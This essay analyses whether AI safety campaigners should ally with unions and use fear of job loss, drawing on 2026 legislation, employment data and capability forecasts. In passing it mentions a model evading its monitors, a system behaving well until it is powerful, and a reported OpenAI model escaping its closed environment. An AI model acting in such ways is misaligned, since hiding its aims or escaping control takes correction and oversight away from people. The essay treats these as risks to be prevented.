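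*Proof of safety before deployment* would reverse the usual burden, so a hospital could not introduce a system until someone had shown it was safe. National Nurses United wants this rule for clinical AI. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60 per cent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The rule would protect nurses' jobs until safety was shown and encourage developers to get better at testing their models. But showing that a model is safe for reading scans does little to establish whether it could help somebody build a weapon. Leicht also warns that rules on models released to the public can miss the main danger, which is powerful models that companies keep to themselves and others might steal.

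*Protection for whistleblowers* deals with that gap more directly, because a company's staff may be outsiders' only source of information about an unreleased model. California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who stumbled on a problem might not be protected. Reports also achieve little unless a regulator can act on them. If AI companies automate their own research, fewer people will be there to notice problems, so protecting jobs there might reduce catastrophic risk quite directly.

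Whistleblower protection is also an obvious basis for cooperation with unions. Another bill that Newsom vetoed would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. A nurse who refuses to follow a faulty alert and a researcher who reports a model that evades its monitors need much the same legal protection against being fired for it.

### One package with separate provisions

Few measures serve both aims, so a coalition could put separate measures in one bill. One part would protect workers, and another would require testing of frontier models. Each partner would vote for the whole bill without having to believe that job loss leads to catastrophe.

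California came close to this on 30 September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the new worker protections beside AB 1864, which will require companies that make synthetic DNA to verify who their customers are and check what genetic material they send out. That could stop someone who had used an AI model to design a dangerous virus from obtaining the DNA needed to make it. The law doesn't take work from electricians or save office jobs, so unions had no reason to oppose it. But the worker protections and AB 1864 were in separate bills that Newsom could sign or veto individually, so neither side's gains depended on the other's.

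The Great American AI Act came closer to a package, because its draft combined worker provisions with oversight of frontier models. But unions rejected it, so the sponsors had little reason to keep the worker provisions when they introduced the oversight part in July.

A new bargain would require concessions from both sides. Safety campaigners would have to spend time and influence on benefits and bargaining rights that don't make models safer, and accept that they might lose Republican or business support as a result. Unions would have to defend rules on frontier models that don't save any of their members' current jobs. Above all, they would have to refuse if Congress offered them the worker provisions without the rules on frontier models. Construction unions would probably insist that the package not restrict data centres, which would rule out a moratorium.

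Money could divide the partners too. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements of his bill, including praise from Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters. But as Roll Call observes, the bill's fund depends on AI companies making high profits. If Congress added a long pause and profits fell, the fund would have less money for workers, and unions might come to see the pause as a threat to their members' benefits. Paying for the fund out of general corporate tax, as Leicht would prefer, would reduce this conflict.

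Negotiations are most likely to remove provisions that cost companies money or let someone else delay their plans. In California, Newsom vetoed a requirement for 45-day notice to unions but signed one for layoff notices. He had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, and Merchant reports that legislators scaled down some of this year's bills to get them passed. Frontier safety legislation followed the same pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then a year later signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. In Congress, the AI taxes and any limit on how fast capabilities grow would probably be dropped first. Reports on layoffs and safety incidents would be the easiest to keep, but a bill reduced to those would not save many jobs or slow a dangerous model.

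The partners could make that outcome less likely by tying the provisions together. For example, new data centres could get federal permits only while both the benefits fund and the testing programme were running, so companies would lose access to new permits if either were cut. Hawley would be a plausible sponsor of such a bill. He co-wrote the one on reporting layoffs, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes him and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

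## Will job losses come early enough to build support for limits?

Mass job losses may come too late to build support for limits on frontier AI. By the end of 2026, young Americans were finding fewer jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful, but overall unemployment was low. The best models were quickly improving at AI research. If both trends continue, dangerous systems could arrive before most workers have a reason to be angry about AI.

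### Employment in late 2026

*The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The job market is weaker than that suggests. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. But there is little sign that AI drove people out of the labour force, since the number of people outside it who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. By then, employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, equal to less than 0.1 per cent of the labour force.

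The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

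Suppose that each set of occupations employed 100 young people in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026 the exposed occupations would have employed about 89 and the others about 110. The shortfall is 21 people, or 19 per cent of 110. About half of it comes from jobs that disappeared and half from growth that occurred only in the other occupations.

By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It grew mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose where people use it more to support their own work. Across all ages and occupations, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

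Other economists doubt that AI caused the gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit that timing better. The Stanford researchers replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the Stanford researchers concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they cannot yet answer definitively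 whether AI is responsible.

Unemployment among recent graduates doesn't seem unusually high. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

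Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't find a programming job and manages a restaurant instead adds to the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also used a national survey with a much smaller sample than the payroll data, so they could more easily have missed a modest effect.

Evidence from France resembles the Stanford findings. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, report that employers gave young people fewer permanent contracts in exposed occupations, while total employment did not differ between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. American firms that spend heavily on AI may even be growing faster. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, found that companies' headcount grew by 10 per cent in the two years after they adopted AI, and that entry-level headcount at the largest spenders grew by 12 per cent.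 But the firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than others, and a firm that grows by taking customers from its rivals may destroy jobs elsewhere.

Call centres are the clearest case of a shrinking occupation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not fallen year on year since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, half of the call centre workers who move to other work end up in customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry, which does other office work as well as running call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this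 industry* (2026).

### The forecasts

These changes are small compared with the losses some people predict. In 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years, so his forecast runs until 2030. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, that Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses. Senator Bernie Sanders's office fears that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, or about 60 per cent of current employment. Other predictions have already proved wrong. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now.

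Tawil sorts the forecasters into three groups. Tawil doesn't discuss campaigns about catastrophe, but each forecast implies a different time for a backlash.

| View | Expected effect on jobs | When a backlash might come |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI replaces a large share of office work within about ten years | Soon, and perhaps suddenly |
| Patient | AI displaces some workers and helps others over several decades or longer | Slowly, with no single shock |
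| Excited | AI creates more work than it eliminates | Perhaps never on a national scale |

The alarmed and the patient disagree about how capable AI will become and how quickly employers will adopt it. In March 2026 each side could point to a test in its favour. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as a professional's on 83 per cent of the office tasks in one test. In the other, the best system tested met the human standard on only about 4 per cent of freelance projects that would take a person several days. The patient also argue that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology; factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity.

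Models have improved a lot since March, which weakens the patient group's argument about capability. Its argument about slow adoption has held up better, with unemployment at 4 per cent. This combination is bad for a job-loss appeal, because AI can become dangerous before employers adopt it and workers lose their jobs.

### A plan to use the backlash

Sterri and Skjelbred offer the most developed plan for turning job losses into a ban on frontier AI research. They were replying to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2025 that preventing small AI accidents could backfire, because people will not support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, and preventing accidents deprives them of warnings. The three philosophers suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to demand a ban.

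Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban may need a visible harm to win support, but they think accidents are the wrong harm to rely on. They doubt it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain future benefit. An accident would also have to be the right size, because companies can call a small one a fixable glitch, and a nearly fatal one might come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no accident at all, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

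Job losses avoid some of these problems. Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses are likely in any case, and a company can't dismiss a million layoffs as a glitch. Layoffs would also anger people who have never thought about AI safety, including unions and small businesses that larger, more automated competitors might ruin.

Job losses would have to come quickly to build support for limits. If AI replaced workers slowly, new industries could absorb many of them, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. Workers who lost their jobs one at a time might also blame themselves for not learning new skills. A sudden shock would leave people unemployed while they searched for work or retrained, and some might give up on retraining because AI could take the next job too. Sterri and Skjelbred expect people who suffer together to see a common cause and organise.

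From there, the plan relies on labour movements to win an international ban. Workers in the countries hit first would demand one, and workers elsewhere would join them because they would expect to lose their jobs too. Unions would press their governments to sign and enforce a treaty. The treaty would freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened employment, which would also prevent more powerful systems that might threaten human survival. Ideally, unions would still allow research on making AI safe, so that governments could one day lift the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that unions might want to ban that research too, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers.

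### What the plan asks advocates to do

The plan has a troubling implication, which Sterri and Skjelbred state themselves. If only a painful shock will make workers organise, advocates have a reason to oppose measures that would soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income, and perhaps even to favour faster automation. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", Sterri and Skjelbred write. They think speeding up automation may be right for a considerable time, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

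They call the strategy "ethically dubious" but defend it as better than deliberately exploiting accidents, which they argue is closer to terrorism. People generally think it is permissible to harm workers through automation, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. A common view in business ethics is that a firm may replace its staff with machines whenever this is profitable, if it treats the staff fairly, for example by giving them due notice.

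This defence relies on benefits that the plan is meant to cut short. Automation may be acceptable because displaced workers, or at least their children, eventually share in a richer economy. If the ban succeeded, AI would stop improving before most of those gains arrived, and the workers would have lost their jobs largely to create anger that builds support for the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that the workers would gain by surviving. But they would then be arguing that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm now to prevent an uncertain catastrophe later, which they found doubtful when Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne applied the same argument to accidents.

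Workers are unlikely to follow people who did nothing to protect their jobs, so Sterri and Skjelbred propose that some advocates speed up automation while others befriend the unions and lead the backlash. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the plan becoming public and failing, although they have already published it in an academic journal that union officials can read.

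Campaigners could keep much of the benefit more honestly by supporting help for displaced workers, agreeing on their demands with unions in advance, and pressing for a ban if a wave of layoffs came anyway. This would probably produce less anger than deliberately letting people suffer, but unions would have more reason to trust the campaigners, and nobody would have to keep a secret. Unlike Sterri and Skjelbred, PauseAI asks for a pause now instead of waiting for the layoffs.

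### Would workers organise?

So far, the losses have come in the form that Sterri and Skjelbred think least likely to start a movement. The gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring in exposed occupations, which is gradual and hard to see. A 23-year-old whose applications go unanswered has no former colleagues to protest with, usually has no union, and can't be sure that AI was the reason. Many would probably blame themselves, judging by the focus groups in which people thought it was up to them to retrain.

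An international ban would be even harder to win. American unions are already divided over data centres, and workers' interests also differ between countries. If companies in rich countries cut costs by moving call-centre work to Manila as well as by using chatbots, Filipino workers could gain while American workers lost. A worldwide ban would also need the agreement of China, which has no independent trade unions to demand one. Its government might sign a treaty for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of AI, but that would not be the result of pressure from labour movements.

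### Which would come first, mass layoffs or dangerous AI?

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that their plan would work too late. A company needs customers, contracts and often a regulator's approval to automate an industry, but it can train a dangerous model without any of these. They reply that investors will pay for training only if they expect profits, so AI companies have to release products as they go and show that people will buy them. If so, rapid automation should come before models that threaten human survival.

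Investors need to expect profits, but AI products can make money without causing mass unemployment. Programmers, lawyers and analysts may pay for a tool that makes them faster and still keep their jobs. Technology companies are already funding data centres that will use more power than Los Angeles, even though unemployment is low. Investors can also fund the next model in the hope of future profits.

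AI companies can also use their best models for their own research. This would automate the jobs of a few thousand people, too few to show up in national unemployment figures, but it could greatly speed up the development of more powerful systems.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that job losses may come soon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

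The table extends this trend and the one in the Stanford data, assuming that task length keeps growing tenfold a year and that the gap for young workers keeps widening by four percentage points every eleven months.

| Date | Task a model completes half the time | Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 21% |
| November 2027 | 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks | 25% |
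| November 2028 | 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work | 30% |

Neither trend is certain to continue. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision. Employers might also adopt AI suddenly once it is reliable enough. But if both trends continued, models would be attempting year-long research projects while most older workers still noticed little change in their own jobs.

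The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move at about this speed. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the dates are much less certain than METR's measurements.

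AI that could do its developers' research would not immediately be a catastrophe, and a ban might still come in time. If AI could beat experts at nearly everything, employers would probably replace workers fast enough to cause the shock that Sterri and Skjelbred want. But campaigners might then have only months to use the anger to win a treaty. Even an ordinary law can take longer, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

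Sterri and Skjelbred allow that people might mobilise before automation happens, because they reasonably expect it. If so, the appeal could work in time even if the layoffs came late. But Americans did not ask for more protection when Menon and Zhang told them that AI would soon take over many jobs. The investor argument may hold if AI research turns out to be harder to automate than METR's results suggest, but it is a poor reason for campaigners to wait.

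### How much unemployment would change politics?

For now, AI is not near the top of voters' concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. In late November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans which party would better handle foreign policy, the economy, crime, and taxes and spending, but did not include AI. The omission is weak evidence because pollsters can't ask about everything, but they tend to choose issues on which they expect voters to judge the parties.

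Some worry about AI may be counted as worry about the economy. A paralegal who fears replacement could easily name the economy as the most important issue, but so could anyone whose pay isn't keeping up with prices. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the past year while inflation was 3.7 per cent. A candidate can promise both of them cheaper groceries without mentioning AI. National rankings also miss local anger, such as the anger shown in November's votes against data centres.

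Anton Leicht thinks that even a small rise in unemployment could change the politics of AI. An increase of one percentage point would mean about 1.7 million more unemployed Americans, roughly twelve times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If many of them were office workers who had expected secure careers, they would complain to politicians.

The size of the rise would probably matter less than what people blamed for it. A rise of half a point would only return unemployment to its level of November 2025, which did not lead Congress to limit AI. This time, voters would have to blame AI rather than interest rates or the president. Even then, Congress could respond with longer unemployment benefits instead of limits on frontier models. A small rise could give campaigners a much larger audience, but they would still have to persuade that audience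 to support limits on AI development.

### If the losses never come

If AI never causes mass unemployment, the effect on the appeal to fear of job loss will depend on why. If AI stops improving, the appeal will lose its force, but the risk of catastrophe will probably fall too, so campaigners will need the appeal less.

It would be worse for campaigners if AI kept improving while people kept their jobs. New industries might create enough work, as the excited group expects, or employers might be slow to replace their staff. The loss of workers' influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be further off, but a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous. PauseAI could still say that AI companies *intend* to automate every job, but few people would find that alarming after several years of full employment. Unions would have less reason to stay in an alliance, especially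 if their members were earning more because of AI. Campaigners would need a warning that doesn't depend on employment, such as the account of the OpenAI model that escaped its closed environment, which persuaded conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

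## What does the appeal cost the advocates who use it?

So far, the appeal has most clearly harmed advocates by drawing suspicion. Critics on the right and the left have accused campaigns built on everyday worries of being fronts for people with another agenda, and the accusation probably helped to split one coalition. Advocates often worry more that catastrophic risk will be dropped from the laws their allies win. That has not clearly happened yet, but few bills have got far enough to test it.

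### Leicht's warnings

Anton Leicht argued in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), before most of the current campaigns existed, that labour issues tend to overshadow any issue they join. Voters notice job losses, because unemployment figures are always in the news and AI could affect so many occupations that most people would know someone who had lost work. Voters also care enough about job security that it strongly influences how they vote. And politicians have campaigned on jobs for so long that they have old policies they can reuse. Leicht's example is the January 2025 press conference for Stargate, the data centre project, where executives promised to transform science and productivity and journalists kept asking about jobs.

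Leicht sees three options for people who want AI safety policy:

- **Ally with threatened workers.** They might support a slowdown, much as SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047. But officials who favour the technology industry would then find it harder to see safety rules as part of a pro-technology programme.
- **Ally with the technology's supporters.** Many safety advocates also believe that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, and friends in government might spare them a long public campaign. But if voters turned against AI, the next government might turn against the safety agenda too.
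- **Stay out.** Advocates could offer technical proposals to anyone who would listen. But a slowdown or a treaty is expensive, and politicians rarely pay that price for an issue that helps neither side. A single group that broke ranks could also make all the others look partisan.

The second option has become harder. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September campaign by Trump administration officials against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose followers have gone into AI safety. Trump also quickly rejected an international slowdown, so an advocate who had spent 2025 courting the administration would have made little progress toward one.

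In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht goes further and urges funders to stay away from popular movements. A movement needs a simple demand it can repeat for years, but useful safety policy changes with the technology. Leicht thinks a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. Supporters of an AI safety movement would have no similar way to measure a fall in extinction risk, so they would struggle to tell whether a change of demand was progress or betrayal.

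Leicht compares such a movement with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one policy. The campaign could not move its supporters on to another cause, and the UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. The comparison is less discouraging than Leicht intends, because the Leave campaign got its policy. Campaigners who wanted only a treaty against superintelligence might happily accept winning it and then losing their supporters, although governments would have to keep enforcing the treaty long after those supporters had left.

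Leicht doesn't object to every campaign about jobs. He recommends narrow groups that can credibly speak for one constituency, and mentions labour and artists as possibilities. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He opposes a broad movement whose members join because of jobs or the environment but whose founders want their support for a different cause.

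### The case for a broader movement

Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing branch of Humans First, thinks staying out is the riskier choice. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI either way, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who can add their own power. McCoy would start with the people AI has already harmed, because they will "fight the hardest".

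John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now and the AI Risk Network, says advocates who refuse to talk about anything except extinction are "not getting anywhere". He wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, and thinks the main task is to convince them that they can make a difference.

Turnout supports them. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that about 200 people came to a San Francisco protest on 21 March 2026, then the largest AI safety protest in American history. In September 2025, hundreds had attended a planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred of them spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning.

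But the comparison isn't quite fair to the San Francisco protesters. Their organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said he had not aimed for the largest possible crowd and had chosen a demand that AI company staff could support. The people in Howell were also angry about water, electricity and the loss of rural land. Their turnout shows that a local threat can draw a crowd, but not that fear of job loss would.

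The extinction argument has gained support since then. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. ControlAI's strategy is to raise superintelligence directly with lawmakers, the media and civil society, because it thinks a problem must become common knowledge before anyone can solve it. McCoy could answer that people can report this belief to a pollster without acting on it politically, and AI's low rank among voters' priorities supports him.

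### Catastrophic risk could drop out of the bill

Leicht expects politicians to look for the easiest response to public anger. Many policies would satisfy people who want "AI regulation" without making a dangerous model any safer. A senator whose voters fear for their jobs could propose requiring companies to give notice of layoffs, which would not change how frontier models are trained.

Humans First is the closest thing to a trial of this. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026 to build a popular movement on AI safety. It launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing branch. In April it became a purely conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, and then turned to data centres. McCoy helped set up the left-wing branch as a separate organisation and has since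 left.

At a Humans First protest in New Jersey in July, more than thirty people demonstrated against a local data centre. Those who spoke to the reporter mostly knew little about the group beyond its name. Its leaders were still concerned about frontier AI, however. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) covers their May letter, which asked for a form of licensing that would require government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Kremer was still making the case for AI safety in Congress in July. But there was little sign of the demand for licensing among the demonstrators, and it isn't clear that they would object if a negotiator offered to stop the data centre and drop the licensing.

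Congress has so far done the opposite of what Leicht feared. When the sponsors of the Great American AI Act shortened it in July 2026, they kept the oversight of frontier models and cut the provisions for workers. This is weak evidence against him, because he was describing what would happen once people were visibly losing their jobs to AI, and unemployment was low when the bill was shortened. McCoy's reply also deserves weight, since an issue with no organised supporters might never get into a bill at all.

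### Supporters could leave after their own victory

*Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that people who defeat a data centre will stay for larger questions about AI. It cites an analysis by Heatmap, a climate news site, which found that more than 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. About 40 per cent of the contested projects were cancelled. One developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. The neighbours in Matthews had won, but their win might only delay AI companies.

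Workers may be slower to leave the campaign than people who joined over a planning dispute, because such a dispute ends with a decision, while each new model can threaten more jobs. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 the year after winning its own contract protections, which is encouraging, but it is only one union.

A different difficulty is that the labour movement as a whole may not have a clear demand. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that if you asked the head of the AFL-CIO what should happen on AI policy, "I don't think there would be a clear answer." A partner without a clear demand is unlikely to declare victory and leave early, but it is also hard to enlist for a particular rule on frontier models.

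Advocates can lose their original supporters as well. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears human extinction from AI, joined the London march that PauseAI helped to organise in February 2026. He called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to support what felt to him like general left-wing hostility to technology companies. The organisers, however, thought the marchers had found common ground. Joe Allen, who helped to found Humans First, wanted a movement that was not tied to a political party, and left after the group split.

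A union and a safety group could ease some of these problems by agreeing in advance what each will do for the other after the first win, so that neither has to rely on enthusiasm. The agreement would have to be modest, because union leaders can't promise that members will march for a cause they haven't adopted.

### Experts could lose credibility

Experts can damage their reputation by sounding more certain about jobs than the evidence allows. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks labour could become "optional for the economy" if companies achieve artificial general intelligence. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans. If a campaigner says mass unemployment will arrive by 2028 and is wrong, people will be less likely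 to believe the campaigner about extinction, a claim the public cannot check in advance.

Advocates can easily misuse layoff counts. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, runs a website called JobLoss.ai. The encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI* says that by April 2026 the site had counted more than 127,000 lost jobs for which AI was cited as a contributing factor. Employers sometimes blame AI for cuts that had other causes, so a campaigner who presents this total as the number of jobs AI has destroyed is overclaiming. PauseAI avoids this problem by talking about what companies intend.

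Experts also have to decide what to do when an ally exaggerates. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, although data centres use little of it compared with farms or factories. Some AI safety advocates think the water complaint is greatly overstated. Saying so annoys their allies, but if they keep quiet, a critic can fairly ask what else they would leave uncorrected. They would face the same choice if a union blamed AI for layoffs that AI had not caused.

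A campaigner's loose language can hurt the experts too. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. He was talking about extinction, not jobs, so the risk applies to popular campaigning in general. But a job-loss appeal is meant to make the campaign bigger and angrier, which could increase that risk.

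Leicht notes that research on protest often finds that radical groups help moderate ones, provided the public can tell them apart. This distinction is hard to see when both depend on the same few donors. Shared funding is also a problem for his own advice, because a narrow workers' group would lose much of its value if journalists found that an AI safety foundation had paid to create it.

### Opponents call the campaign manipulation

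Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the most direct version of this charge. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by an unnamed British group, which found that warnings of extinction largely failed but warnings about war, the environment, jobs and children worked better. He expected a flood of warnings on those more effective themes.

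Ng accepts that lost jobs are tragic and that each of these subjects deserves serious attention, but he objects to one-sided claims chosen for their effect. He worries about a repeat of what happened to nuclear power, which he says oil companies worked for years to make people fear. By his account, the result was more air pollution and millions of early deaths. He also argues that "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs caused by over-hiring, has inflated public fear.

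Message testing alone is a poor reason to call a campaign dishonest. Charities and political parties do it constantly, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* published its results. A doctor who learns that smokers ignore warnings about cancer but listen to warnings about wrinkles can honestly mention wrinkles, because smoking causes both. The doctor would be dishonest only if smoking did not cause wrinkles, or if a patient asked about cancer and got no answer. Ng's criticism is strong against campaigners who don't believe their claim about jobs, but much weaker against those who believe it and are open about their concern about catastrophic risk.

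His criticism is also practical, since opponents can use survey results to question advocates' motives. Leicht thinks that 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of a wider public mood, and they discount that sign if it appears to have been manufactured.

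Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some Trump allies soon suspected Humans First of being an "astroturf" group, a fake grassroots campaign that hides wealthy backers. The suspicion rested on the group's link to the Center for AI Safety, whose funders had included the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and supporter of effective altruism. Kremer replied that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know him. But the group did start with a loan from the Center for AI Safety. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and declined to give the amount.

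Suspicion also came from the left. At a Humans First meeting in New York in March, a reporter for Spitfire News asked where the money came from, and an organiser named the Center for AI Safety. She noted that critics call such groups a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which the groups deny. Yet she found the audience thoughtful and sincere, including a 20-year-old engineering student worried about entry-level jobs.

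Transformer, whose own main funder is Moskovitz's foundation, thinks the accusations were a significant reason for the April split. Kremer says the left and right work too differently to share an organisation. Both may be true, but if Transformer is right, accusations that circulated mainly on X and in private conversations in Washington helped break up a coalition within weeks of its launch.

Some accusations go well beyond their evidence. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, Wang (2026) alleges that the summer's calls to slow AI were planned in advance. Much of the evidence is past jobs, forum accounts and donations, which show that the people involved know each other and share beliefs. Wang also says that Anthropic is the primary funder of Public First, an advocacy group for AI safeguards. Axios'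 *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million, a quarter of the total.

But critics can point to Public First, which is tied to a political committee that supports Republicans, called Defending Our Values, and one that supports Democrats, called Jobs and Democracy. Voters could not tell from either name that the parent organisation works on AI safety.

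The manipulation charge has probably reduced advocates' access in Washington more than their support among the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. That growth can't be attributed to the attacks, because alarming news about AI came out in the same months.

### The objection from the left

Many people on the left reject talk of catastrophe because they think it flatters the industry. They call it *criti-hype*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also sounds like a machine worth enormous investment. Each company can even cite the danger as a reason to build the machine, saying that a less careful rival would otherwise build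 it first. Seymour thinks worried AI researchers are mistaken rather than lying. In his view, a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, and researchers wrongly treat patterns in its output as intentions.

Some people who raise this objection also apply it to job loss, which makes it awkward for a job-loss appeal. Bender and Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, include mass job replacement among the claims they set out to deflate. LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, says employers use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder work. Some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly hired them back. If employers do use the threat this way, a leaflet saying that AI will soon take workers' jobs could help employers in pay negotiations and harm the people it was meant to recruit, even if everything it said about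 catastrophe were true.

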